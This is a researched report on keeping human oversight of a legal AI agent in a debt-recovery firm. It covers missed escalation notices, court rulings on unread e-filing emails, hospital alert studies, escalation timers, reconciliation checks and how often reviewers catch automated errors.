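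Saving every correction automatically would also be risky, because the agent might turn Marsh's decision into a general rule that a bank confirmation from a debtor proves payment. She accepted the £2,000 because the client confirmed it, and the next debtor's confirmation may be forged. Marsh should therefore say whether her correction applies to this matter, to this client or to every matter. A correction for every matter works like a change to a letter template, so a solicitor should approve its exact wording and test it on some old files first.

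In this case, the wording of the rule matters less than the fact that the firm's copy of the ledger ended in February. The firm should update its copy and find every other matter that relies on it, even where no debtor has complained, because some debtors will have paid and then ignored the firm's letters, assuming that the supplier would sort it out.

### Who is responsible in between?

The supervising lawyer remains professionally responsible for the matter throughout a handoff, but responsibility for the next step changes hands. For a time, nobody may be working on that step, because the agent stops work once it has sent the record and Marsh may not yet know that the matter is waiting for her.

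Kennedy describes a company whose shipping route has become dangerous. One system identifies the affected suppliers, another extracts the notice clauses from their contracts, and a third drafts messages. Then the company misses a deadline for giving notice, and nobody can say who was responsible for sending it.

A firm can close the gap by making the supervising lawyer responsible for the next step until a named person acknowledges the item. If Marsh is the supervising lawyer, she is responsible for the step even before she has seen the record, so the firm must give her a list of every item awaiting acknowledgment. If the agent escalates 100 items over a five-day week and they wait half a day on average to be acknowledged, the list would have about ten items at any time, which one person can check.

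The same gap occurs when the lawyer hands work back to the agent. Marsh sends her answer and thinks the matter is finished, but the agent may not read the answer or may fail to apply it. She should remain responsible until the matter record shows £4,400 and the old claim form is marked out of date, even if the agent tells her it has made the change.

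## How notifications are missed and who bears the loss

Helen Marsh has until 4 p.m. on 14 May to decide what the flour supplier should claim in Matter 212. The agent has paused for her decision and assembled a good record addressed to her by name, but this won't help if she never learns that the record exists.

American courts have dealt with many lawyers who missed automatic court emails, and researchers have counted how often doctors overlook electronic alerts about test results. In both situations, a computer sends a message to a busy professional and often nobody checks that the person has taken it in, though neither involves a legal AI agent.

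### From the agent's pause to the lawyer's decision

A notification has to get through seven stages before it does any good.

| Stage | How the request about matter 212 could fail |
|---|---|
| Generated | The agent pauses, but the firm has turned on messages only for finished tasks |
| Sent | The message goes to an address Marsh stopped using in March |
| Delivered | The firm's spam filter deletes it |
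| Placed where she looks | It lands in a folder or portal that she rarely opens |
| Seen | She is on leave, or it sits in a shared inbox that Tom Reid assumes she is watching |
| Understood | The subject line reads "Matter 212 updated", so she takes it for a routine report |
| Acted on | She reads it on her phone between meetings and forgets it |

A log entry that reads "delivered" covers only the first three stages. Lawyers have lost cases at the later ones too.

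Outdated addresses are a common cause of missed notifications. The law firm Reed Smith describes an October 2025 case in Louisiana about a knee implant. The patient's lawyer registered with the federal court's electronic filing system, then changed his email address and never updated it there. He received nothing more from the court and did not reappear until five months after it had entered judgment against his client. The judge called this gross carelessness and refused to reopen the case.

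Spam filters can cause losses even when a notice is sent to the right address. ABA Journal's *Law firm's automatic deletion of spam emails is blamed for failure* reports that a Florida firm's email system apparently classed a court order on legal fees as spam and deleted it. The firm missed its deadline to appeal, and neither the trial judge nor the appeals court would excuse the mistake.

A message can also disappear after someone has opened it. *American Boat Company, Inc. v. Unknown Sunken Barge* (Shepherd, 2009), a federal appeals judgment, describes one such case. The court had emailed notice of an order to the firm's two registered recipients, a lawyer and his secretary. The lawyer was on holiday, so the secretary was checking both accounts, sometimes from the computer at the front desk. The firm's email program deleted a message from the server once it had been opened on any machine.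 An expert was 95% certain that the secretary had opened the notice at the front desk, which would have kept it from reaching her own computer. Nobody on the client's side found the order for four months, and by then it was too late to appeal.

Lawyers can receive a notification and still misunderstand what happened. Duane Morris' *The Dangers of Relying on ECF Notices* describes how 18 lawyers in a patent case, *Two-Way Media v. AT&T*, received emails that wrongly described court orders. The lawyers relied on the emails without opening the orders, which had denied their client's motions. According to Burr & Forman's *ECF Fail*, three of the emails mentioned only permission to file sealed documents. The client lost its chance to appeal a $40 million judgment. An agent that writes its own subject lines could mislead a solicitor in the same way, and she has less reason to open the item if the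 subject line seems informative.

### *Rollins v. Home Depot*

Kevin Rollins sued his employer, Home Depot, over injuries he suffered while moving a bathtub. After the case moved from state to federal court, his lawyer, Aaron Allison, agreed to receive filings through the court's electronic system. The deadline for motions that could end the case without a trial was 11 May 2020, according to Midpage's *Rollins v. Home Depot USA* (2021).

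Home Depot filed a motion for summary judgment on 7 May. Every earlier notice in the case had arrived in the firm's main inbox, but the email system put this one in a folder labelled "Other", which Allison did not regularly check. ABA Journal's *5th Circuit warns of 'cautionary tale for every attorney'* recounts that he contacted Home Depot's lawyer a few days later to discuss a settlement and still did not learn of the motion. He did not respond within the 14 days allowed.

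On 27 May the court granted the motion and entered judgment against Rollins. Notice of that order also went to a junk folder, according to HR Daily Advisor. Allison found out on 3 June, when he again contacted Home Depot's lawyer about a settlement.

He asked the trial court to alter its judgment under Rule 59(e) of the federal civil rules, which permits this on the grounds of new evidence, a change in the law or a manifest error. The court refused. On 9 August 2021 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the refusal. Its opinion began by calling the case "a cautionary tale" for lawyers who use electronic filing.

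600 Camp's *Get Your E-Notices* sets out the federal rule that service through the court's system is complete when the document is filed or sent, so Home Depot had served its motion whether or not Allison saw the email. The judges reasoned that Allison had supplied the address and was better placed than the court or Home Depot to make sure his email worked. He could also have checked the docket, the court's list of everything filed in the case, once the deadline for motions had passed. The judges did not question his good faith, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *Lessons from A Cautionary Tale in the Era of Efiling*. They declined to consider whether Rollins had a good answer to the motion, because Allison had not raised the point in the trial court.

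The argument about the docket is the hardest to answer, because if Allison had checked it on 12 May, he would have found the motion with nine days left to respond.

Allison told the ABA Journal that the rules of procedure and electronic filing "need to be changed". He said that his firm had never had trouble with court emails before, and that Home Depot's lawyer had continued settlement talks, apparently knowing that Allison was unaware of the motion. The firm later found the message in an "obscure part" of its system, and the file had become corrupted.

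Allison has a point about the settlement talks, since a single sentence from his opponent would have prevented the loss. But Berliner's *A Cautionary Tale of E-Filing* observes that this did not sway the court, and it advises lawyers not to rely on emailed notices. The rule also has a sensible purpose, because if an unread email paused a deadline, a party could gain time by not reading its email. Allison's complaint is more persuasive as an argument for a small addition to the rules, such as a duty to contact a silent opponent before the court ends a case.

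### Why courts usually refuse

The Fifth Circuit relied on its own 2019 decision in *Trevino v. City of Fort Worth* (FindLaw), which concerned a woman who had died of an overdose in police custody. Her family's lawyers missed the city's motion to dismiss because the case had been on hold and so was not on their list of active matters, they had never registered with the court's filing system, and defective antivirus software had sent the court's emails to a spam folder. They conceded that all this was within their reasonable control, and the court held that spam-folder mistakes do not justify reopening a judgment.

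The Fifth Circuit had taken the same view nine years earlier in *Onwuchekwe v. Okeke* (2010). The lawyers said their email settings had caused them to miss one crucial notice, but they had received every other message from the court. The judges thought the trial court could reasonably doubt this explanation, and could refuse relief even if it were true.

The Fifth Circuit's *Atamian v. University of Texas* (2019) is closer to what might happen in a firm with an agent. A professor's lawyers had until 11 June 2018 to appeal. The court's email reached the firm, and any log of it would have shown a successful delivery, but when someone forwarded it to the lawyer in charge, the copy went to his junk mail. He filed the appeal two days late, on 13 June. The trial court would not excuse the delay, so the appeals court had no power to consider the case.

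Illness and computer trouble do not necessarily excuse a missed notification. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Blum v. Alachua County* (2025), the lawyer blamed a computer virus and heart surgery for missing four court documents. He gave no dates for the virus, had answered other orders from home and had missed deadlines throughout the case. The court upheld the refusal to reopen the case, quoting an earlier decision that electronic dockets make the burden of checking "minimal".

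These rulings are slightly less severe than they look. An appeals court usually asks only whether the trial judge's decision was reasonable, so upholding a refusal does not always mean the judge had to refuse. Some judges have forgiven very similar mistakes.

### When a missed notice was excused

In *Davids v. North Iowa Community School District*, a 2015 case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa, the plaintiffs' lawyers missed both a motion for summary judgment and an order setting a final date to answer it. They searched two months of email records and found neither notice, and nobody established why. Judge Mark Bennett set the judgment aside, finding that their reliance on the court's emails was "not wholly unreasonable" and that the problem was outside their reasonable control. They had no history of ignoring deadlines, and reopening the case would do the other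 side little harm. The judge agreed that checking the docket would have been better, but did not think the failure was serious enough to end the case.

The lawyer in *Wheaton v. Robert H. Irwin Motors, Inc* (2022), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, had a weaker excuse. Only one order had gone to his spam folder, and he had also failed to answer an earlier motion and been slow to hand over documents. Federal judges weigh the harm to the other side, the length of the delay, the reason for it and the lawyer's good faith. Judge Steven McAuliffe thought the reason weighed against the lawyer because the spam folder explained the failure but didn't excuse it. He still reopened the case because dismissal would have been too harsh a penalty for what the lawyer had done. The lawyer had to personally pay up to $5,000 of the defendants' legal fees.

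The rules are more lenient toward people who want to appeal late because they did not learn in time that they had lost. Venable's *No Need to Notify Anew* (2025) describes a prisoner who moved from federal to state custody just as the court dismissed his claim. The judgment took more than 90 days to reach him, past the 60-day limit for appealing, and the trial court reopened the time to appeal.

Under that rule, a document can be properly served even if it is never received. In *Shuler v. Orangeburg County Sheriff's Department*, as reported by FindLaw, a lawyer representing herself had moved without telling the court, so the post office returned the judgment. The Fourth Circuit held that mailing the judgment to her last known address counted as service but that she had not received notice. It sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether she deserved more time. Fault still matters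 in that decision. In an earlier dispute over telecommunications bills, also reported by FindLaw, a trial judge excused a lawyer who had left an old email address in the court's system, but the Second Circuit disagreed.

The outcomes depend mostly on where the message failed. Lawyers generally lose when it reached their firm or failed because of something they controlled, such as an address or a filter. They do better when nobody can trace the message, they noticed the problem quickly and their record is otherwise good. But *Wheaton* and *Trevino* both involved spam folders, so the judge matters too. The invented firm is in England, where these decisions are not binding. Since *Denton v TH White* (2014), English courts have considered how serious a missed deadline was, why it happened and what would be just in all the circumstances. A solicitor whose only explanation is an unread message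 from the firm's own software would have a poor reason for missing the deadline.

### Spain's court portal

Spain delivers most court documents to lawyers and other legal representatives through online portals, mainly LexNET. Each representative has a virtual mailbox. A document left unopened there for three days takes legal effect as if the representative had read it.

Representatives can also ask for an alert, such as an email or text message, when something arrives. Spain's Constitutional Court (Tribunal Constitucional) considered a case in which no alert was sent in *Sentencia 6/2019, de 17 de enero de 2019* (2019). A court in Ponferrada had ordered a company to pay a worker €8,508.54 and put its judgment in the mailbox of the company's representative on 26 October 2016. He worked at the other end of the country, where the employment courts did not use LexNET, and did not look in the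 mailbox until 10 November, after the deadline for announcing an appeal had passed. He had given the Ponferrada court an email address, but it had sent nothing there.

Under the law, a missing alert does not invalidate the document in the mailbox. The Constitutional Court (Tribunal Constitucional) upheld that provision by a majority, as its *Nota informativa Nº 3/2019* (2019) announced. The Spanish legal scholar Cotino Hueso criticises the judgment in *La preocupante falta de garantías constitucionales y administrativas en las notificaciones electrónicas* and argues that compulsory electronic notices without alerts leave many people unable to defend themselves.

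The Tribunal Constitucional was more sympathetic two years later, in *Sentencia 79/2021, de 19 de abril de 2021* (2021). A court in Zaragoza had moved from LexNET to a new portal in June 2018, shortly before giving judgment. The regional government told local professional bodies about the change, but a representative from Salamanca heard nothing until the following January. He kept checking LexNET while the court sent the judgment, and then the enforcement proceedings, to the new portal. His clients learned that they had lost when the court seized money in their bank accounts.

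The Constitutional Court found no irregularity in how the Zaragoza court had sent the documents. The Zaragoza court's mistake was to automatically treat the judgment as delivered because it was available on the portal, even after the clients had explained what had happened. Its own records showed that the representative had opened none of the documents. The Constitutional Court annulled everything from the attempted delivery of the judgment onwards.

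A firm's review queue works much like LexNET, with the item in one place and the alert about it in another. Changing software is likely to cause problems, because a solicitor may keep checking a queue that no longer receives items and assume that nothing needs review.

But the firm has no reason to copy the three-day rule. Courts treat an unopened document as read so that one side cannot delay the other by ignoring its mailbox. Nobody inside the firm gains from delay as an opponent might, so treating Marsh's silence as consent after three days would protect no one. It would only let the agent claim £6,400 even if she had not looked at the bank's confirmation.

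### Who pays for the mistake

Rollins lost his injury claim even though he had done nothing wrong. The Eleventh Circuit acknowledged in *Blum*, quoting an older case, that this approach appears to "penalize innocent clients for the forgetfulness of their attorneys". A client can sue the lawyer for negligence, but usually has to prove that the original claim would have succeeded. Rollins, whose claim never reached a jury, would have needed to show that Home Depot was responsible for his injury.

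If Marsh misses the request about matter 212 and the agent waits, the flour supplier gets its money later, which is a small loss because the legal time limit is years away. If the agent carries on instead, the café company faces a claim for £2,000 that it has already paid, and perhaps a default judgment that it must spend time and money getting a court to set aside. The supplier may have to contribute to those costs, which it could recover from the firm. The café company suffers most from the mistake, but it would usually have no negligence claim against the firm because it is not the firm's client.

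The agent's supplier may well pay nothing, because it will have a log of the message being sent and software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability.

### What hospitals have measured

Court decisions show how messages get lost but not how often, because they cover only disputed losses. The best figures come from clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where software alerts doctors to abnormal test results and records whether they open the alerts.

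Singh and colleagues (2009), in *Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, tracked 1,196 alerts about scans. A year later, in *Notification of Abnormal Lab Test Results in an Electronic Medical Record*, they tracked 1,163 alerts about laboratory tests. They counted an alert as acknowledged if the clinician opened it within two weeks. They also read patients' records and contacted clinicians to see whether anyone had acted on the result within about a month.

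| | Scans | Laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,196 | 1,163 |
| Not opened within two weeks | 18.1% | 10.2% |
| No timely follow-up, all alerts | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| No timely follow-up, opened alerts | 7.3% | 6.4% |
| No timely follow-up, unopened alerts | 9.7% | 10.1% |

In both studies, opening the alert made little difference to whether a result was followed up in time, and the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians had opened the alerts for about 138 of the 171 results that nobody followed up in time. A firm that measures only whether its solicitors open their notifications would therefore miss most failures of this kind.

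Clinicians still acted on about nine in ten of the results whose alerts went unopened, presumably because they found them in the patient's record or were already expecting them. Marsh has fewer ways to come across matter 212 without an alert, since the agent does the daily work on the file and she may have no other reason to open it.

When the software sent a scan alert to two clinicians instead of one, the odds that it went unopened roughly doubled, as did the odds that nobody followed up the result. Each clinician may have assumed that the other would deal with it, but the cases with two recipients may also have been more complicated. When the radiologist also spoke to the clinician, the odds of a missed follow-up were about one-eighth as high.

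These studies are more than fifteen years old and come from a health service with unusually complete records, so their percentages will not transfer to a law firm, but they give a sense of scale. If solicitors failed to follow up 7% of the invented firm's 100 weekly escalations, seven matters a week would stall or go wrong.

People miss notifications partly because they receive so many. For *Information Overload and Missed Test Results in Electronic Health Record–Based Settings*, Singh and colleagues (2013) later surveyed 2,590 primary-care practitioners in the same health service. The practitioners' median estimate was 63 alerts a day. About 70% said they received more alerts than they could manage effectively, and 30% said they had personally missed a result in a way that delayed a patient's care. People's memories of their own mistakes are unreliable, but they seem more likely to understate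 the 30% figure than to exaggerate it.

Hospital wards have a more extreme version of the problem. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the monitors on 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, of which 187 per bed per day were audible. They examined 12,671 alarms that signaled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged 89% of them false. A nurse who hears that many false alarms has good reason to expect the next one to be false.

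The invented firm will never produce alarms on that scale, but a similar proportion of its alarms could easily be useless. Its solicitors must make about 200 decisions a week. If the agent notified them of all 3,000 steps it takes, only one message in fifteen would need a decision, and Marsh would soon learn to clear the rest without reading them.

### Why no agent case has come to light

There appears to be no public account of a lawyer missing a request from a legal AI agent, but this does not show that missed requests are rare.

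Most missed notifications would do limited harm. The agent waits, someone notices a week later, and the firm apologises to the client. In England, solicitors must be open with clients when something goes wrong, but that duty does not extend to the public. If the client loses money, the firm and its insurer will probably settle the claim privately.

The profession's statistics would probably not show that a missed notification caused a missed deadline. The ABA's *Profile of Legal Malpractice Claims*, which draws on insurers' data, separates failing to calendar a deadline from failing to react to one on the calendar. A deadline missed because nobody read an agent's request could be counted under either heading. The profile also counts only claims against lawyers, so it omits missed deadlines that did no damage or that a court excused.

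A court would see only the missed date unless the lawyer explained how it was missed, and a lawyer with no prospect of relief has no reason to volunteer that. Allison's "Other" folder became public because he had to explain what happened when he sought relief from the judgment. In *American Boat*, it took a hearing and two computer experts to find the likely cause, and nobody ever examined the computer at the front desk.

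The failure may also be invisible to the firm. If its software treats silence as consent, the matter record may show that the approval period ended and the agent proceeded, which looks much like a decision to let it.

Finally, published judgments appear long after the events they concern. Fifteen months passed between Home Depot's motion and the Fifth Circuit's opinion, and more than five years between the lost email in *American Boat* and the final ruling. Thomson Reuters put its legal agent on general sale in the United States only in August 2026, so a request that a lawyer missed that month might not appear in an appeals court opinion until late 2027 or much later.

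## Making sure an unanswered request is noticed

Even if a firm corrects Helen Marsh's email address, adjusts its spam filter and writes clearer subject lines, some messages will still go unnoticed. It should therefore track the decision itself. When the agent pauses matter 212, software opens a record stating that the firm must decide how much to claim. The record stays open until somebody decides, and the email is only one way to direct Marsh to it.

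*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling business agents, separates the pending approval from the notification about it. An escalation creates a pending approval in the name of whoever must decide, and the software notifies that person. The agent stays suspended until an answer arrives. If the email is lost, the firm can still list its pending approvals and see that the one for matter 212 has been open for two days.

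*AutoSwarm* (2026), which concerns groups of agents that divide up work, adds a useful check to prevent two parties from waiting for each other. Before an agent starts to wait for an answer, the software confirms that the recipient can give one without needing the agent to finish first. This problem could easily arise at a debt firm. The agent waits for Marsh to decide about the £2,000, while Marsh waits for a bank statement that she assumes the agent has requested from the client. Reminding her wouldn't help, because she thinks the agent has to act first.

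### Two timers and a telephone call

Each open decision needs one named owner with the power to make it. Jarmak advises firms to assign authority before accountability. The second person in line needs the same power. If Tom Reid can read Marsh's matters but can't approve anything on them, passing him the request achieves little.

The software then runs two timers. One measures how long the item has gone unacknowledged, and its limit can be short because pressing "I have this" takes seconds. The other counts down the time left to decide, which the firm sets by working backwards from the legal deadline.

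Suppose a debtor in another matter has counterclaimed, and the firm must file its defence to the counterclaim by 4 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The firm wants a day and a half to finish the document and a spare day in case the court's portal fails, so it needs a decision by Wednesday morning.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 10 a.m. | The software opens the item in Marsh's name and notifies her |
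| Monday, 2 p.m. | If nobody has acknowledged it, the software notifies Reid |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | If there is still no acknowledgement, the office manager telephones Marsh, then Reid, then the managing partner |
| Wednesday, 10 a.m. | If nobody has decided, the manager telephones again, even if someone has acknowledged the item |
| Thursday, 4 p.m. | The firm's own deadline for filing |
| Friday, 4 p.m. | The court's deadline |

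If the agent asks its question on Thursday, the firm should start by telephoning. If Marsh is on leave, the request should go to Reid first. If nobody answers, the agent should stop opening new matters, since its next questions would go to the same people.

The timers must run outside the agent, because an agent that has crashed can't remind anyone. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further and have separate software issue the escalations, so that an agent can't suppress or bypass them.

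### How much a second person helps

Suppose the software sends a request correctly 99% of the time, the mail system delivers it 97% of the time, and the solicitor notices it 90% of the time. Having noticed it, the solicitor decides in time on 95% of occasions. These figures are invented, and each applies only to requests that got through the stage before. The chance that a request gets all the way through is

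**0.99 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.82**

About 18 of the firm's 100 weekly escalations would therefore fail, though no single stage fails more than one time in ten.

If Reid is added with the same 18% chance of failing, and his failures are unrelated to Marsh's, both fail on 0.18 × 0.18 of the requests, or about three in 100.

That result depends on the two routes being independent. If both emails pass through one filter, and it deletes both copies of three requests in every 100, neither Marsh nor Reid will see those three. Each would miss about 15% of the other 97 for other reasons, so about two more would be missed by both, making about five in total. Copying in more colleagues could not bring the total below three, but a telephone call could, because it doesn't go through the filter. Blycha and colleagues make the same point about safeguards in general, and advise spreading them across different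 mechanisms and organisations.

Notifying both solicitors at once could make things worse. The hospital studies found that more alerts went unopened when two clinicians received them. If each solicitor relied on the other, and each one's chance of noticing a request fell from 90% to 60%, about 20 requests in 100 would fail, more than with Marsh alone. This is a good reason to notify Reid only after Marsh's time to respond has run out.

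The acknowledgement timer isn't enough, because Marsh may acknowledge a request and then forget it. On these figures she does so with about four requests in 100. The decision timer is there to catch those four. Without it, Reid would never hear of them, and there would be about seven failures in total instead of three.

### What happened when researchers telephoned

Meyer, Murphy and Singh (2016), in *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers*, tested a similar sequence on 369 patients whose doctors had not followed up possible signs of cancer. The researchers first sent the doctors secure emails, which led to follow-up in 11.1% of cases. A week later they started phoning the doctor or a nurse, up to three times, and 68.6% of the remaining cases then got follow-up. When they couldn't reach anyone, they told the clinic's director, which led to follow-up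 in five of 11 cases.

These doctors had already missed the finding once, so email would probably work better for a first request. Some would also have acted without any message. By the final review, 73.4% of the patients had received a diagnostic evaluation, compared with 52.2% in a control group, so the whole sequence added about 21 percentage points.

Of the 98 patients who still had no follow-up, 92 had a doctor or nurse whom the researchers had reached by telephone. The directors heard only about cases where nobody had picked up, so for those 92 the sequence ended with the call, even though no follow-up had taken place. A law firm would make the same mistake if its office manager ticked off matter 212 after speaking to Marsh, without checking that Marsh had acted.

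Telephone notification can be reliable. Staff at a hospital laboratory in Palma, Spain, telephone urgent results and record who took each call. If they can't reach an outpatient's doctor, they ring the emergency services. *Assessment of a laboratory critical risk result notification protocol* (Delgado Rodríguez, Pastor García and colleagues, 2019) found that staff had tried and failed to reach anyone about only 14 of 5,601 critical results. But reaching someone did not guarantee action. The study found 54 corrective actions in the records of 86 outpatients, though doctors may have acted without writing it down.

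### What the agent should do if nobody answers

The firm has to decide in advance what the agent will do if nobody answers its request. The agent can wait, proceed as if it had permission, or take a limited step that keeps the firm's options open. The right choice depends on what happens to the client while the request is unanswered.

| Case | Wait | Proceed | Take a protective step |
|---|---|---|---|
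| An unsent payment reminder | Payment may arrive a few days later | The debtor may get a letter that should not have gone | None needed |
| A limitation period about to expire | The client may lose the claim | A claim goes to court that no lawyer has checked | A member of staff files a claim form that a solicitor approved earlier |
| A settlement offer that lapses on Friday | The client loses the offer | The client may be bound to a deal it didn't want | Ask the debtor for more time and tell the client |

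For the reminder, waiting is clearly best. The florist with cancer loses nothing if her letter sits in a queue over the weekend.

A limitation period is the legal time limit for starting a claim, which in England is six years for most unpaid invoices. Once it has passed, the debtor can use the delay to defeat even a good claim. Waiting is therefore the most harmful choice, even though the agent looks cautious by doing nothing. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing business agents, lets an organisation choose whether to end or hold an operation when an approval times out. Either choice would suit one of its examples, permanently blocking a bank account, but would let the limitation period run out on an unpaid invoice.

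Yet the agent can't file the claim itself. California's guidance forbids autonomous filing, and an English solicitor should read every claim form. California's guidance also prevents the agent from asking the court on its own to extend an ordinary court deadline, because that would be communicating with the court.

The solution is to get the approval early. Blycha and colleagues compare a person who sets an agent's limits in advance to an investor who fixes the prices at which shares will be bought and sold. Trades within those limits are fairly treated as the investor's own. Marsh could likewise approve a finished claim form in December and direct the firm to file it on 10 January unless she withdraws it. The comparison is weaker for a claim, because the debtor might pay at Christmas. Any new payment or email should therefore cancel her approval and move the matter to the telephone stage.

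This arrangement would satisfy the State Bar of California's requirement that a lawyer review and approve each document before it goes to court. It is less clear whether software that submits the approved form in January, with nobody present, would be filing "autonomously", but the question doesn't arise if a member of staff submits it.

Leaving the settlement offer unanswered has the same effect as rejecting it. Suppose the debtor offers £4,000 if the client accepts by 5 p.m. on Friday. The agent can't accept, because that choice belongs to the client. But it could tell the client about the offer at the same time as it tells Marsh, and send the debtor a short request for more time from a template that Marsh has approved. In English law, a counter-offer normally ends the original offer, but merely asking for more time does not. If the agent added that the client might take £4,200, it could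 end the £4,000 offer. In California, on the cautious reading, a person would have to review the email to the debtor too.

Any protective step has to happen early enough that a person can still respond if it fails. For example, the debtor may refuse to extend the offer, or the court may reject the claim form because the fee is wrong.

### What existing tools do with an unanswered request

A firm will probably build its queue on software designed for other work, and the default settings can be surprising.

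PagerDuty makes software that alerts on-call engineers when a computer system breaks. According to PagerDuty's *Escalation Policy Basics*, the software notifies the first person immediately and moves to the next if nobody acknowledges, resolves or reassigns the problem within 30 minutes, unless the customer sets a different time. It skips a level where nobody is on duty. It can repeat the whole list up to nine times, after which the problem stays with the last person and the notifications stop. With two people, nine repeats and the default timing, notifications about a request sent at 5 p.m. on a Friday would stop at about 3 a.m. on Saturday.

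Acknowledging the problem also stops the escalation, so nobody would be alerted again about the four forgotten requests in the calculation. A competing product, incident.io, has a setting that addresses this. *Repeating acknowledged escalations* explains that the software can restart the escalation from the beginning if someone has acknowledged the problem but the alert is still active. A law firm would want to turn this setting on and keep the alert active until a solicitor records a decision.

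Changing the list of people doesn't affect open requests, because PagerDuty keeps using the list as it was when each request began. If Marsh leaves the firm, someone must reassign her open requests as well as take her name off the list.

In Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automating office tasks, an automated process fails after waiting 28 days for an approval, but the request stays in the approver's list, according to Microsoft's *approvals known issues*. Marsh could approve a claim form on day 30, see her approval accepted, and never learn that the process had already failed. A process can also get stuck if it creates the request and starts waiting for the reply in two separate steps, and the reply arrives between them.

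Microsoft's archived page *Long-lived approvals and flows on Common Data Service* describes a workaround for the time limit. The firm stores the approval in a database, separate from the message, and a second process acts on the answer even if the first has expired.

According to Microsoft's *How to*, an approver in Power Automate can reassign a request to a colleague, but the requester can only cancel it and change the process. Reassignment therefore depends on the person who may be absent. A request can also go to several people, and either the first reply or everyone's reply decides it. If everyone must reply, one solicitor on holiday can hold up the matter.

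Reminders may not be switched on by default. Atlassian's *Remind change reviewers automatically* tells users of Jira Service Management, which handles internal requests, to build the reminder themselves as an automation rule. ServiceNow's approval software comes with reminders and escalation notices already active, according to its *Notifications in Advanced Approval Management*. Before relying on any of these products, the firm should send itself a test request, leave it unanswered, and check whether a reminder arrives.

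### A daily check that doesn't depend on alerts

A timer can't catch a request that the agent never created or a court email that never arrived, because nothing starts it. The firm needs a separate check that compares its records directly, which accountants call *reconciliation*.

Software at a hospital in Houston was supposed to alert a patient's doctor whenever a screening test found blood in the stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer. In *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*, Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009) traced back test results that nobody had followed up. When the software didn't know which doctor had ordered a test, laboratory staff entered one of their own as a placeholder, and a wrong setting then sent the alert only to that person. More than a third of the positive results never reached the patient's doctor.

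The share of affected results without timely follow-up fell from 29.9% to 5.4% after the hospital corrected the setting. The share hardly changed for unaffected results, so the correction very probably caused the improvement.

The law firm can make a similar comparison every morning. Software logs in to the court's system and lists the filings and dates for each active claim. In an American federal case, it would read the docket. English county court claims have no equivalent public docket, so it would read the case status in the court's portal, and someone would add any orders that came by post. The software then compares this list with the firm's calendar, the review queue and the matters the agent has paused.

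| Mismatch | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| The court lists a filing or hearing that isn't in any of the firm's records | A court email went astray |
| The calendar shows a deadline, but no one has a task for it | The agent failed to escalate |
| The agent has paused a matter that isn't in the queue | The software never created the request |
| The queue contains a request, but the agent isn't waiting | The process expired, as in Power Automate |

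A person looks only at the mismatches. If 150 of the firm's 600 matters are active claims and 2% of those have a mismatch on a given day, the person checks three matters. Comparing the court's list of filings with the firm's records would have caught the motion in *Rollins*.

The dates must come from the court's own record. If the agent misread a date and entered it in both the calendar and the queue, comparing those two wouldn't reveal the error. The check can also fail to run without anyone noticing if it sends a report only when something is wrong. The report should therefore appear every morning, even with no mismatches, and a named person should sign it. If there is no signature by 10 a.m., the office manager asks why.

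The North Carolina Bar Association recommends several such precautions, including calendar entries reminding lawyers to check the docket and a separate email account for court notices that colleagues can also access. The calendar entries are the stronger precaution because they work even if every email fails. The shared account needs a named person to read it each day. The association also suggests services that email a lawyer when a docket changes, but those emails could end up in the same spam folder as the court's.

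### How many reminders to send

The timers add few messages. In the invented figures, Marsh and her colleagues receive 100 first requests a week. About 14 go on to Reid because nobody acknowledged them, two lead to a telephone call, and four come back because someone acknowledged them and then did nothing, for a total of roughly 120 messages and calls. If the software instead sent both solicitors four reminders about every request, it would add 800 messages a week, and the solicitors would soon stop reading them.

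The laboratory staff in Palma deliberately left about a quarter of their critical results out of the telephone system. Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues thought this was important because too many calls could make the urgent ones seem less urgent. The firm could likewise give every decision a timer but telephone only about those where delay would do real harm. An unsent reminder letter, for example, could go on the next morning's list.

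Combining messages also helps, because one email listing eight open decisions is easier to deal with than eight emails. ServiceNow can put several requests to one person into a single email and let them approve or reject the whole batch. But letting someone approve all eight with one reply makes it easy to approve requests unread, so the firm should require a separate decision on each.

Reminders can't give the solicitors more time, either. If they have 35 hours of reviews and 20 hours to do them, a reminder about one matter only delays another. Blycha and colleagues propose limiting the rate of escalation and, when an agent exceeds the limit, narrowing what it may do or requiring a second approver. Here a second approver would make the shortage worse, so the firm should narrow what the agent may do. A rise in telephone calls is a useful warning sign. If they go from two a week to ten, and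 the mail system is working, the agent is probably asking for more decisions than two people can make.

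## How well people catch the mistakes of automated systems

When Helen Marsh opens matter 212, she still has to notice that the claim form asks for £2,000 too much. The firm's calculations assume that its solicitors catch 70% of the agent's errors, but that figure is a guess. No published study seems to have measured how often practising lawyers catch a legal agent's mistakes. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, notes that researchers have counted the failures of particular legal tools but not measured how easily people catch them. The nearest evidence comes from law students, court staff and programmers, whose catch rates range from zero to 94%.

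### Reviewing debt claims in Los Angeles

The study closest to the debt firm's work concerns default judgments. Each year, the Superior Court of Los Angeles County has its staff review up to 30,000 requests for these judgments in debt cases. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case and check more than a dozen requirements.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, a serious defect such as an expired time limit should have prevented judgment. In 10% the creditor should have received less, and in 32% the claim needed correcting before judgment. About half of the sample came from requests chosen regardless of outcome, and the court had granted all of these, including six with defects that should have prevented judgment. The debt firm's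 solicitors would have the same four minutes per document if they reviewed everything their agent sends out.

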